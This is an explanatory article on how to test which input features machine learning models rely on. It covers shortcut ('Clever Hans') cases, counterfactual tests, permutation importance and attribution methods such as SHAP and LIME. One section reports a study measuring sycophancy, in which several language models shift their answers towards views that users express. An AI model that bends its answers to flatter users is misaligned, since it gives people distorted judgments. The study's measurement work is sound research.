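# How to verify which input features a learned system relies on

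## What it means for a model to rely on a feature

A machine learning model is a rule for turning inputs into outputs. Engineers supply examples with their correct answers, an algorithm adjusts the rule until its outputs agree with those answers, and the engineers then measure accuracy on examples they held back. Usually nobody specifies which properties of the input the rule should use. A *feature* is any property of the input that can vary, whether a raw part, such as a pixel, a word or a table column, or something people have a name for, such as length or job experience. A model can reach high accuracy by using features its designers never had in mind, and the accuracy figure often doesn't show this. Finding out which features the outputs depend on therefore takes separate tests. Much of this work is called interpretability or explainable AI.

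### The Alzheimer's speech case

Alzheimer's disease affects language, so researchers have tried to detect it from recorded speech. Many have used the Pitt corpus, which contains recordings of people with the disease and healthy volunteers describing the same picture to an interviewer. *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2024) fine-tuned wav2vec 2.0, a neural network that had already learned general patterns of speech from unlabelled audio, to detect the disease. The data were 255 recordings from 168 people with probable or possible Alzheimer's and 242 from 99 healthy controls, and no participant appeared in both the training and the test data. The detector was right 97.2% of the time.

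That result was suspiciously good. The same method reached 81% on Mandarin recordings of the same task, and 80.7% and 77.7% on two competition datasets, ADReSS and ADReSSo, whose organisers had removed noise from Pitt recordings and evened out the volume.

Liu and colleagues then trained a model on the participants' speech alone and tested it on the interviewer's voice, labelling each clip with the participant's diagnosis. It was 83.1% accurate, compared with 64.1% for the same test in Mandarin. Next they cut out all the speech, joined the silent stretches together and trained a new model on those. Accuracy rose to 98.9%, compared with 57.3% on Mandarin silence.

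When the researchers reduced the noise, normalised the volume and retrained the model, the score on silence fell to 63.1% and the score on full recordings fell to 82%. The same cleaning only lowered the Mandarin score on full recordings from 81% to 80.7%, so it probably hadn't destroyed the useful part of the signal. Their explanation is that background noise and other recording conditions differed between the two groups. They did not isolate which condition had the largest effect.

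Some later work on these recordings takes precautions. *Dementia classification from spontaneous speech using wrapper-based feature selection* (2025) describes reducing noise and normalising loudness before measuring the audio. It also leaves recording length out of the classifiers' inputs. Recordings averaged 56.1 seconds for participants with dementia and 47.4 seconds for controls.

### Clever Hans and shortcuts

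The "Clever Hans" in the title of the Alzheimer's paper was a horse that Wilhelm von Osten exhibited in Germany in the early 1900s. Hans tapped out answers to sums with his hoof. In *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst describes fitting the horse with large blinders and comparing trials in which Hans could and could not see the questioner. Hans answered 89% of 56 questions correctly when he saw the questioner and 6% of 35 when he did not. He also failed when the questioner did not know the answer. Questioners unknowingly raised their heads very slightly when the taps reached the right number, and the horse stopped at that movement.

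An earlier attempt with smaller blinders nearly hid Hans's reliance on seeing the questioner. In 39 of 108 trials, nobody could tell whether he had looked around the blinders, and he answered 72% of those correctly. Von Osten counted such trials as "not seen", which made it seem that Hans didn't need to see the questioner at all.

In machine learning, "Clever Hans" behaviour means making correct predictions from the wrong features. The other common term is "shortcut", which *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines as a decision rule that performs well on standard benchmarks but fails under more challenging conditions. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) notes that researchers seldom formalise Clever Hans behaviour, and it treats such behaviour as the same thing as a shortcut.

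Geirhos and colleagues illustrate the idea with pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. A network could tell them apart by shape, location, or number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. A simple network trained on these pictures learned to use location. It did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but no better than chance when location no longer predicted the shape.

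Models usually come to rely on an irrelevant feature because of a coincidence in the data, though apparently that is not the only cause. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection*, Kauffmann, Ruff and colleagues (2020) studied models that learn what normal images look like and flag the rest. One model flagged a contaminated bottle because of fine detail near its rim and largely ignored the contamination in the middle. They attribute this more to the structure of such models than to the training data. Their evidence comes from heat maps of relevant pixels, so it depends on how reliable the method for producing those maps is.

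### Four models that fit the same data

A small example makes the problem exact. Suppose a company uses a model to match CVs to a job. The model takes two features, each 0 or 1:

- A is relevant experience. It is the *intended feature*, one that the designers want the output to depend on.
- B is the presence of a certain job title as a keyword. It is a *spurious feature*, which means that it predicts the right answer in the available data but the designers do not want the output to depend on it.

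The right answer is 1 when the applicant has the relevant experience and 0 otherwise. In the company's past data, every applicant with that experience also wrote the job title on their CV, and nobody else did. Four rules therefore fit the data perfectly: answer 1 if the applicant has the experience, if the CV includes the job title, if both are true, or if at least one is true.

| A (experience) | B (keyword) | A only | B only | A AND B | A OR B |
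|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The company's data contain only the top two rows, where all four models score 100%, so more data of the same kind would not distinguish them. Both of the bottom two rows are needed to do that. The input (1,0) separates "A only" and "A OR B" from the other two models, and (0,1) separates the models within each pair. These four are the only yes-or-no rules on two features that fit the data. With a third feature that always coincides with A and B, 64 rules fit, because six of the eight possible inputs never occur and a rule may give either output on each.

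Real data are rarely this clean, but the exceptions help less than one might hope in telling the models apart. Suppose 50 CVs in 1,000 break the pattern, 25 each way. "A only" still scores 100%, the two mixed models score 97.5% and "B only" scores 95%. A developer could easily take 95% for a decent model with some ordinary error, even though "B only" is wrong on all 50 CVs that break the pattern.

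### Reliance on one input and over a population

A model *relies* on a feature if, over a stated range of inputs, its output changes when that feature changes and the rest stays fixed. If f(a, b) is the output of the CV model, the model relies on B at a given CV when f(a, 0) differs from f(a, 1). The inputs (a, 0) and (a, 1) form a *counterfactual pair*, which is two inputs that differ, as far as possible, in only one feature.

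The range of inputs has to be stated because the answer can depend on it. Within the company's past data, the question of whether the model relies on B has no answer, because no two CVs differ only in B. To answer it, someone has to construct such a pair or find one elsewhere.

Reliance also varies from one input to the next. The output of "A AND B" depends on the keyword only for applicants with experience, while the output of "A OR B" depends on it only for applicants without experience. If "A OR B" scores an applicant who has both, deleting either one leaves the output at 1 because the other is enough. Tests that change one feature at a time will therefore show no reliance on either feature for this applicant, although deleting both changes the output to 0.

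Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, found the same unevenness in an image classifier. About a fifth of the horse pictures in its training set carried a source tag in a corner. Cutting out the tag sharply weakened the "horse" output, and pasting one onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the output from "car" to "horse". The classifier recognised some of the untagged horse pictures by the horse and rider, and some by the wooden hurdles of a riding course. Removing the tag hardly changed the output of a neural network that was also accurate on horses.

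A figure for the whole population averages over such differences. Suppose that 30% of applicants have both experience (A) and the keyword (B), and 70% have neither. Flipping the keyword on every CV changes the output for all applicants under "B only", for 30% under "A AND B", for 70% under "A OR B" and for none under "A only".

Another population measure is "model reliance", which *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018) defines as the model's expected loss (its average error) after scrambling a feature, divided by its loss before. Scrambling means giving each case the feature value of another case drawn at random. A ratio of 1 means no reliance, and a ratio of 2 means that the loss doubles. The toy models make no errors before scrambling, so the ratio is undefined and a tester can report only the increase. Scrambling the keyword raises the error rate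 to 42% for "B only" and to 21% for both "A AND B" and "A OR B". Flipping it had given 30% for "A AND B" and 70% for "A OR B". Both sets of figures are correct, but they mean little unless the tester states what replaced the original values.

Fisher and colleagues also stress that models of nearly equal accuracy may rely on entirely different features. Statisticians call this the Rashomon effect. A finding about one CV model therefore need not hold for another with the same accuracy.

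### Information that is present and information that is used

In the company's data, the keyword predicts the right answer perfectly, but "A only" does not use it. So a feature can carry information about the answer without the model relying on it.

In the Alzheimer's experiments, the model that scored 98.9% on silence was a new one, trained on silence. Its score proves that the silent stretches contained enough information to separate the groups, but it doesn't show how much the original detector, which scored 97.2%, used that information. Retraining on cleaned audio has the same weakness. The interviewer test comes closer to showing what a model relies on, because a single model, trained on participants' speech, still tracked the diagnosis after the participant's voice was gone. But interviewers may talk differently to someone who is struggling with the task. The low Mandarin score suggests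 that this cue is weak, at least in that dataset.

In *All I Hear is Noise*, Jouaiti and Ma (2026) trained classifiers on silence from five other clinical speech datasets and got mixed results. They report weighted F1, an accuracy-like score between 0 and 1.

- On TORGO, a dysarthria dataset, one set of acoustic measurements gave 0.90 from silence and 0.82 from full audio. TORGO has only 15 speakers, so a test set of a fifth of them is about three people.
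- On MDVR-KCL, a Parkinson's dataset, a larger set of measurements gave 0.52 from silence and 0.87 from full audio, which is roughly what one would hope to see.
- On DAIC-WOZ, a depression dataset, the larger set gave 0.67 and 0.66. Always answering "not depressed" would score about 0.66 given the proportions in that dataset, so the match between silence and speech says little there.
- UCLASS contains only people who stutter, so the classifier had to name the recording site instead. It scored 0.89 from silence. That becomes a problem for diagnosis wherever patients and controls were recorded in different places.

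Jouaiti and Ma claim that substantial predictive information exists outside the speech, but they say they have not shown that all of the performance comes from it.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Many tools describe a model's behaviour without changing its inputs one by one. Some give each feature an attribution score, a number for its contribution to an output, and some models produce explanations in words. *Faithfulness* is how accurately such an explanation describes the model's behaviour. It is easy to confuse with *plausibility*, which is how reasonable the explanation looks to people, whether or not it is faithful.

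Suppose "B only" accepts an applicant who has both the experience and the keyword, and the software displays "accepted for relevant experience". A recruiter would find this explanation convincing, but it is false. The true explanation, "accepted because the CV contains the job title", would probably draw a complaint, which would be useful because it would concern what the model does.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, as when a judge trusts the stated reasons for a prediction that a defendant will reoffend. They also hold that human ratings cannot measure faithfulness, because people who already understood the model would not need the explanation. Better decisions by users do not show that an explanation is faithful either. In their example, a tool highlights random content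 words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn when to trust the model, but every highlight would misrepresent how it works. Because any explanation simplifies, they prefer grading faithfulness by model, task or type of input to demanding it in full.

### Embeddings and dual encoders

Most current matching systems turn each input into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents it, rather than working on neat columns like A and B. Inputs can then be compared by the distance or angle between their embeddings. The wav2vec network in the Alzheimer's study produced 1,024 numbers per recording. A *dual encoder* embeds two inputs separately, such as a CV and a job advert, and scores their match by the similarity of the embeddings. A common similarity measure is the dot product, which multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results.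 A dual encoder that ranks documents for a search query is called a *dense retriever*.

All four CV models fit this form. Let the CV's embedding be (A, B). If the advert's embedding is (1, 0), the dot product is A, and accepting every score of at least 1 gives "A only". With (0, 1), the same cut-off gives "B only". With (1, 1), the score is A + B, so a cut-off of 2 gives "A AND B" and a cut-off of 1 gives "A OR B". In a trained system, there may be no single entry that represents experience or a keyword, and a high score shows only that two lists of numbers are similar. *Semantic drift* is a mismatch between what the score measures and what the designers mean by a match, and it can be present on the first day or appear after months of use.

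## Changing one feature and measuring the output

The most direct way to find out whether a model relies on a feature is to change that feature, leave everything else alone and compare the outputs. Pfungst did this with a horse, using blinders to control whether it could see the questioner. The test is easier with a trained model, because a tester can submit an input twice and change only one feature the second time.

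### The paired test

Suppose the company's CV matcher scores each CV from 0 to 100 instead of giving a yes or no, and someone wants to know whether the score depends on the job title keyword. The test has five steps.

1. State the feature and the range of inputs. "The CV contains this job title" is specific enough to test. "The CV sounds senior" is not, until someone decides which edits count. The range might be all the CVs that arrived for one post last year.
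2. Build a counterfactual pair from each CV in a random sample, with the title in one version and not in the other.
3. Hold the rest fixed. Adding a line also makes a CV longer, so the version without the title should get a neutral line of the same length.
4. Score both versions with the same model and settings. If the output varies from run to run, score each version several times and take the average.
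5. Subtract one score from the other in each pair, and test the mean difference against zero.

The usual tool for the last step is the paired t-test. Let d be the score with the title minus the score without it, d̄ the mean of d over n pairs, and s the standard deviation of d. Then

t = d̄ / (s / √n)

The bottom of the fraction is the standard error, which estimates how much the mean difference would vary from one sample of CVs to another. Here is an example with six CVs.

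| CV | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score without the title | 52 | 61 | 47 | 70 | 58 | 66 |
| Score with the title | 58 | 64 | 55 | 72 | 63 | 72 |
| Difference | 6 | 3 | 8 | 2 | 5 | 6 |

The mean difference is 5 and the standard deviation is 2.19, so t = 5 / (2.19 / √6) = 5.59. If the title made no difference on average, t would fall outside ±2.57 in only 5% of samples of six pairs, assuming the differences are roughly normally distributed. The 95% confidence interval for the effect runs from 2.7 to 7.3 points. Treating the two rows of scores as unrelated groups would give a t of only 1.1, because the CVs differ from each other much more than the title changes any of them.

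If a model always gives the same output for the same input, a single non-zero difference proves that it relies on the title for that CV. The t-test checks only the average difference across all the CVs in the range. If the title adds 5 points to half the CVs and subtracts 5 from the other half, that average is zero even though the model relies on the title every time. Testers should therefore look at the individual differences too. They should also report the size of the effect, since with enough pairs even a tenth of a point becomes statistically significant.

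### Tests for no change and tests for a change

The designers want the score to stay the same with or without the job title, so a test of the title is an *invariance test*. They want the score to rise when an applicant gains relevant experience, so a test of experience is a *directional test*. Both tests are needed because a model that gives every CV the same score passes every invariance test, and one that raises the score for any added text passes the directional test.

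The result also depends on which CV the tester starts with. In the four yes-or-no models, where A is experience and B is the keyword, adding experience to a CV without the keyword changes the output of "A only" and "A OR B", while adding it to a CV with the keyword changes the output of "A only" and "A AND B". Only the output of "A only" changes in both cases, so a tester who tried just one kind of CV could not distinguish it from a model that also relies on the keyword.

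A *contrast set* applies the directional idea to a test set. People edit existing test examples slightly so that the right answer changes. For instance, they could remove the experience from a CV that has both features and leave the job title. The right answer changes from 1 to 0, but "B only" and "A OR B" still output 1.

### A test of sycophancy in language models

Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to shift its answers towards whatever view the user expresses. Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, measured it with counterfactual pairs. They took 500 items from each of three datasets:

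- AITA contains personal conflicts from Reddit, and the model judges whether the poster was in the wrong.
- LFQA contains questions with two answers each, and the model picks the better answer.
- DebateQA contains contested questions, such as whether video games make kids smarter.

The test doesn't need correct answers, because it only compares a model's answers with each other.

To each item they added a sentence that leaned one way or the other, such as "It's certainly A" or "It's certainly not A". The sentences expressed three levels of confidence (possible, probable and certain) and took several grammatical forms, including plain statements, questions and commands beginning "Consider that". Six models gave one-word answers. The score is

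S = log₁₀ [(P₊ + τ) / (P₋ + τ)]

P₊ is the share of items on which the model gives a chosen reference answer, such as "A", after the user nudges it towards that answer. P₋ is the share after the user nudges it away, and τ is 0.000001, to prevent division by zero. A score of 0 means the nudges make no difference, and a score of 1 means the model gives the reference answer ten times as often when nudged towards it as when nudged away.

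On AITA, average scores ranged from 0.13 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 0.52 for Mistral Large 3. A score of 0.52 means the model gave an answer a little over three times as often when nudged towards it. On LFQA, averages ranged from 0.25 for Claude Opus 4.6 to 1.35 for Mistral. On DebateQA, Claude Haiku 4.5 moved slightly away from the nudge, with an average of -0.06. When the nudge was a question expressing certainty, it scored -0.97, so it said "yes" about one-ninth as often after a nudge towards "yes".

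Mistral's 1.35 is an average over twelve kinds of nudge, and a single score of 5.97 raises it. With 500 items, a score can exceed about 2.7 only if the model never chose A after a nudge away from it, and the size of the score then depends mostly on τ. The other eleven kinds average 0.93, which is still a large effect.

To check whether S differed from zero, Bhalla and Gligorić used bootstrap intervals instead of a paired t-test, because a log ratio of two proportions may be far from normally distributed. They drew 5,000 resamples of the items, recomputed S each time and took the middle 95% of the results. Averaged over the models, S was above zero on every dataset at every level of confidence. They used paired t-tests only to compare one level of confidence with the next.

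More confident nudges generally had more effect. For Llama 4 Scout on LFQA, commands scored 0.28, 0.95 and 1.83 as confidence rose. The paper describes this steady rise as common to all the models, but its full results include exceptions, such as 0.19, 0.73 and 0.42 for Gemma 3 4B on the same task. The comparison is also flawed because only the low-confidence command ends with "will you?", so the step from low to medium changes two features at once.

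Some of the pairs have the same problem. In one, the sentence leaning one way ends with "will you?" and the other with "won't you?", and a few other pairs switch between "the" and "an". Some DebateQA items aren't yes-or-no questions. One asks whether cancel culture promotes accountability or suppresses free speech, and it is hard to say which answer "It is probably not the case" supports. These flaws probably matter less than the word "not", but the plain statements are cleaner evidence than the commands.

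The researchers then tried to reduce the effect on DebateQA. Telling models not to be sycophantic worked unevenly and made some of them worse. When they prompted Llama to consider what it would answer if the user had suggested the opposite, its score at medium confidence fell from 0.97 to 0.07. A model that always said "yes" would also score 0, so they checked that the answers were still mixed. They also gave Claude Sonnet real evidence for or against a claim and found that it still responded to it. This in effect added a directional test to an invariance test.

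### Shuffling a feature across a dataset

Writing pairs takes time, and many datasets are too large for it. *Permutation importance* takes the replacement values from the data instead. The tester shuffles one column of the dataset, leaves the other columns and the correct answers in place, and measures how much worse the model's predictions become. Leo Breiman introduced the method in 2001 for random forests, which are models that combine many decision trees.

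The model reliance measure of Fisher and colleagues puts this in a formula. Let X₁ be the feature under test, X₂ all the other features, Y the right answer and L the loss. Draw two cases, a and b, independently from the population. Then

e_orig = average of L(f, (Y, X₁, X₂))

e_switch = average of L(f, (Y of b, X₁ of a, X₂ of b))

MR = e_switch / e_orig

For a dataset of n cases, e_switch can be estimated by averaging the model's error over all n(n − 1) ways to give one case another case's value of the feature. Splitting the data in half and swapping the feature between the halves takes less computation. The ratio of e_switch to the original error can be below 1, for instance when a model treats a feature as a good sign although it is a bad one, because scrambling the feature then reduces the error.

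For the CV models, the figure to report is the difference, e_switch − e_orig. Suppose half the applicants have both A and B, and half have neither. Shuffling B makes all four combinations equally common. "A only" is still always right, while "B only" is right half the time. "A AND B" now rejects applicants with experience but no keyword, and "A OR B" accepts those with the keyword but no experience, so each is wrong on a quarter of the CVs.

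| Model | Accuracy before | B shuffled freely | B shuffled among CVs with equal A | A and B shuffled together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| B only | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| A AND B | 1.0 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| A OR B | 1.0 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

These figures also depend on how common the feature is. If a share p of applicants have both features, shuffling B makes "B only" wrong on 2p(1 − p) of all applicants. That is half of them at p = 0.5 but only about 2% at p = 0.01, even though the model uses only the keyword in both cases. A low permutation score for a rare feature is therefore weak evidence that a model ignores it.

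Since many models can fit the same data, Fisher and colleagues also propose *model class reliance*, the lowest and highest reliance on a feature among all models that perform nearly as well as a reference model. For the four CV models, the loss from shuffling B ranges from 0 to 0.5, so the company cannot tell from its data whether a good model needs the keyword. Fisher and colleagues applied the method to COMPAS, a proprietary program that predicts reoffending, and concluded that race, sex and proxies for them were probably not the dominant factors in its scores. That conclusion assumes their class of models includes a good one that relies on those features as much as COMPAS does.

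### The dispute over marginal and conditional importance

Free shuffling measures *marginal* importance, because the new values come from the feature's overall distribution. Shuffling only among cases that match on the other features measures *conditional* importance. In the company's data, all CVs with the same A also have the same B, so shuffling B among them changes nothing. All four models keep an accuracy of 1.0, including "B only", which uses no other feature.

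Fisher and colleagues describe their conditional version of model reliance as a measure of how much a model uses the information in one feature that the other features don't also provide. In their example, a model predicts promotion from age and accumulated wealth, and someone wants to know what wealth contributes beyond age. When A equals B, the keyword provides no information beyond experience, so zero is the correct value for this measure, however the model uses the keyword.

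The argument for conditional importance is that free shuffling creates unrealistic inputs. Hooker and Mentch (2019) argue in *Please Stop Permuting Features* that when features are correlated, shuffling forces a model to extrapolate to inputs unlike any it has seen. A later version, with Zhou as a third author, is titled *Unrestricted Permutation Forces Extrapolation*. In one simulation, ten features determined the output through a known formula, and the first two had a correlation of 0.9. Shuffling made random forests and neural networks seem to rely more on those two than on three other features with the same weight in the formula. The correlated pair often ranked above a feature with a larger weight too. For linear models, shuffling ranked the features correctly.

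A smaller simulation shows why. Only x₁ affected the outcome, but x₂ was correlated with x₁. Where there were data, x₂ had little effect on the forests' predictions. In regions without data, each tree predicted an average from whichever part of the data its splits reached, and those splits sometimes grouped cases by x₂. Shuffling moved many cases into these empty regions, so x₂ appeared important. The problem with neural networks was that their predictions in the empty regions varied widely from one trained network to another.

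The effect can be very large. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), including Rudin, who helped develop model reliance, accept the objection in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*. They fitted a linear model with interactions to Boston house prices. Freely shuffling ZN, a zoning variable, raised the squared error by about 220. The variance of the prices is about 84, so the model did much worse than guessing the average price for every house.

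The proposed remedy converts the values to a bell-shaped scale, predicts each feature from the others, and shuffles only the part that the prediction misses. This reduced ZN's importance to 0.72. A second method, which restricts the shuffle by generating artificial copies of the features called knockoffs, left it at 54, so the result depends heavily on which correction is used. A random forest trained on the same data was much less affected. The theoretical guarantee for both methods requires the features to depend on each other in a particular way, called a Gaussian copula.

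Conditional importance can fall when features are correlated, even if a feature's effect on the output stays the same. In the ten-feature simulation, Borgonovo and colleagues calculated the first feature's true conditional importance as 0.167 when it was independent of the second and 0.033 when their correlation was 0.9. The formula gave it the same weight both times, so a given change in the feature moved the output by the same amount. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) argues that conditional shuffling can substantially understate the importance of highly correlated features.

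Another response is that the choice depends on the purpose. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek et al., 2020) argues this for Shapley values, a kind of attribution score that involves the same choice. An applicant rejected by a bank wants to know what the bank's model responds to, so the explanation should break the correlations between features. A biologist looking for genes that affect a drug response cares little about one particular model and would rather spread credit over all the genes that carry the information.

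Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion take a third position in *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025). They hold that a feature should get zero importance exactly when it adds no information beyond the other features. They also expect a well-trained model to learn to ignore such features, so free shuffling would score them near zero too. *Conditional Feature Importance revisited* (2025) offers some support, since the models it tested relied less on an irrelevant correlated feature as the training data grew. It still recommends conditional sampling for real datasets of limited size. The argument also assumes that no feature is an exact function of the others, so it doesn't apply to the company's data. When A equals B, neither adds information beyond the other, but a model may use either one.

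Free shuffling is better for checking what an existing model relies on, as long as the new combinations could really occur. Applicants with the right experience and a different job title will eventually appear, and the model's treatment of them matters even if the training data had none. There is no need to test impossible cases, such as people who finished high school before they were born, an example from Borgonovo and colleagues. A tester can run both kinds of shuffle and investigate any large difference between the results. *TRIP* (2025) provides a statistical test for scores that extrapolation has inflated, and *xplainfi* (2026) describes an R package that computes both measures.

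Retraining without the feature avoids strange inputs, and Hooker and Mentch recommend it as one alternative. But it compares two models, and as Fisher and colleagues point out, the comparison doesn't measure how much either one relies on the feature. If the company deletes the keyword column and retrains, the new model will learn "A only" and score 100%, so the keyword will seem unimportant even if the model already in use is "B only".

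### Redundant features

Changing one feature at a time can also miss reliance when another feature can take its place. For example, if a system accepts anyone with the keyword or experience, deleting one of them from the CV of an applicant who has both won't change the result. Free shuffling does detect reliance on the keyword here, because it also gives the keyword to people without experience.

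Shuffling A and B together, so that each applicant receives both values from the same other applicant, lowers the accuracy of all four models to 0.5. This shows that the models depend on the pair, and it creates no unfamiliar combinations. It doesn't show which of the two features a model uses, so the "A only" and "B only" models give the same result. Also testing the models on constructed inputs such as (1,0) and (0,1) distinguishes them.

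Hooker and Mentch likewise suggest removing or shuffling correlated features in pairs and then retraining, and they note that single-feature scores cannot reproduce a pair's joint importance. But pairs may not be enough. If any one of three features is sufficient for acceptance, an applicant with all three will still be accepted after any two are removed. Ten features have 45 pairs but 1,023 possible groups, so testers usually have to guess which features might substitute for each other, using correlations in the data or knowledge of the subject.

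## How attribution scores are computed and what they can imply

Testing every group of features soon requires too much computation, so many tools instead produce an *attribution*, which gives each input feature a score for its contribution to one output. Most methods compare the input with a *baseline*, a reference input or distribution of inputs that represents the absence of features. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, trace many disagreements between methods to choices such as the baseline and conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions.

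In the CV matcher example, the applicant has both experience and the keyword, (1,1), and the baseline applicant has neither, (0,0). Some methods depend on how the output changes as the inputs move between 0 and 1, so the yes-or-no rules need smooth versions. The product AB equals "A AND B" on all four possible CVs, and A + B − AB equals "A OR B".

### Gradients and Integrated Gradients

The *gradient* gives the slope of the output with respect to each feature at the input, and it uses no baseline. In a linear model, these slopes are the coefficients. For AND, written as AB, the slope with respect to A is B, which is 1 at the input (1,1). For OR, written as A + B − AB, the slope with respect to A is 1 − B, which is 0 at the same input. By symmetry, the slopes with respect to B are the same, so each feature scores 1 for AND and 0 for OR.

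Gradients miss a feature's effect where the output levels off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, although x is the only input and setting it to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0.

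Their method, *Integrated Gradients*, averages the slopes along the straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x and multiplies by the distance travelled:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

In the example, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. Multiplying the average slope, 0.5, by the distance, 2, gives x a score of 1, which is the whole change in the output. With several features, the scores add up to F(x) − F(x′) if the model is smooth enough. Software approximates the integral with 20 to 300 gradient calculations.

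On the path from (0,0) to (1,1), A and B both equal α. The slope with respect to A is then α for AB and 1 − α for A + B − AB. Both slopes average 0.5 along the path, so each feature scores 0.5 for both rules.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline where the output is close to zero, such as a black image. But a feature that equals its baseline value always scores zero, as every black pixel does when the baseline is a black image. For AND in the CV example, changing the baseline to (0,1) gives experience a score of 1 and the keyword a score of 0, although removing the keyword would still get the applicant rejected. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) cites several studies in which different baselines led to very different scores.

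### Shapley values and SHAP

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. Here the features are the players. Let v(S) be the output when only the features in group S are present, and let M be the number of features. The score of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every group S that leaves out i. This is the same as adding the features one at a time in every possible order and averaging the change when i arrives. For AND, adding experience first changes nothing, and adding it after the keyword raises the output from 0 to 1. For OR, adding it first raises the output to 1, and adding it second changes nothing. The average is 0.5 in both cases, the same as with Integrated Gradients.

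Integrated Gradients and Shapley values don't always agree. If the output is the smaller of x₁ and x₂, the input is (1, 3) and the baseline is (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to x₁, while Shapley values split it equally between x₁ and x₂. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one answer is somewhat subjective.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which applies Shapley values to a model's expected output. They show that among explanations that add up one score per feature, only Shapley values meet three conditions:

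- Local accuracy: the scores and a constant add up to the output.
- Missingness: an absent feature scores zero.
- Consistency: if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever else is present, its score does not fall.

This result assumes a definition of v(S), and there is more than one. Lundberg and Lee define it as the conditional average of the model's output given the known values of the features in S. For convenience, most software instead fills in the absent features independently of the known ones, which gives a marginal average. The two kinds of shuffling differ in the same way.

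Suppose the baseline distribution is a set of applicants, half with both features and half with neither. For the "B only" model and an applicant with both features, (1,1), marginal SHAP gives the keyword 0.5 and experience 0. Conditional SHAP gives each feature 0.25, even though the model doesn't use experience, because knowing that an applicant has experience also reveals that the CV contains the keyword.

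With M features there are 2ᴹ groups, so software usually examines only a sample of them.

### LIME

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) replaces the model near one input with a simpler one that people can read. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe the procedure for text and images:

1. Break the input into pieces, such as words or patches of similar pixels.
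2. Make many copies with random pieces missing. A missing word is deleted and a missing patch turns grey, so the deletion or the grey patch does the work of a baseline.
3. Run the model on each copy.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the outputs from which pieces are present, with more weight on copies close to the original. Its coefficients are the scores.

Formally, LIME chooses the simple model g that minimises

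Σ π(z) × [f(z) − g(z′)]² + Ω(g)

Here z is an altered copy, z′ records which pieces it keeps, and Ω penalises complicated explanations, for instance by limiting the number of words. The weight is π(z) = exp(−D² / σ²), where D is the distance between z and the original, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls as D grows.

In the CV example, the scores depend heavily on the choice of σ. If all four possible CVs count equally, a linear fit with a constant term gives each feature a score of 0.5 for both AND and OR. If a CV with one feature removed counts half as much as the original, and a CV with both removed counts one-sixteenth as much, the same fit gives each feature 0.86 for AND and 0.14 for OR.

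Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to find a shortcut in a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out data. The explanation for one post highlighted the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either topic. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to "Atheism".

If the model is highly non-linear even near the input, there may be no faithful linear explanation. A large fitting error is some evidence of this. For example, if the four possible inputs to AND are weighted equally, the best linear fit predicts 0.75 at (1,1), where the true output is 1.

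Lundberg and Lee later showed that a different set of weights makes the same kind of regression return Shapley values. Their version, Kernel SHAP, forces the fit to be exact when all the features are present and when none are.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

*Layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP) uses the network's internal calculations instead of altered inputs. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, treat the output as a quantity of "relevance" and divide it among the neurons one layer down. They then divide each neuron's share in the same way until they reach the pixels. In their basic rule, neuron i receives from neuron k

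Rᵢ←ₖ = Rₖ × aᵢwᵢₖ / Σₕ aₕwₕₖ

where Rₖ is the relevance of k, aᵢ is the activation of i, and wᵢₖ is the weight of the connection between them. A neuron's relevance is the sum of what it receives, and the total stays equal to f(x) at every layer.

Many different sets of scores can keep the total constant. Bach and colleagues acknowledge this, and they define LRP as a set of constraints that several algorithms could meet. Their basic rule also fails when the denominator is zero. The "ε-rule" avoids this by adding a constant ε with the same sign as the denominator, but some relevance is then lost between the output and the input. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* uses this rule with ε = 1 in the classification layer.

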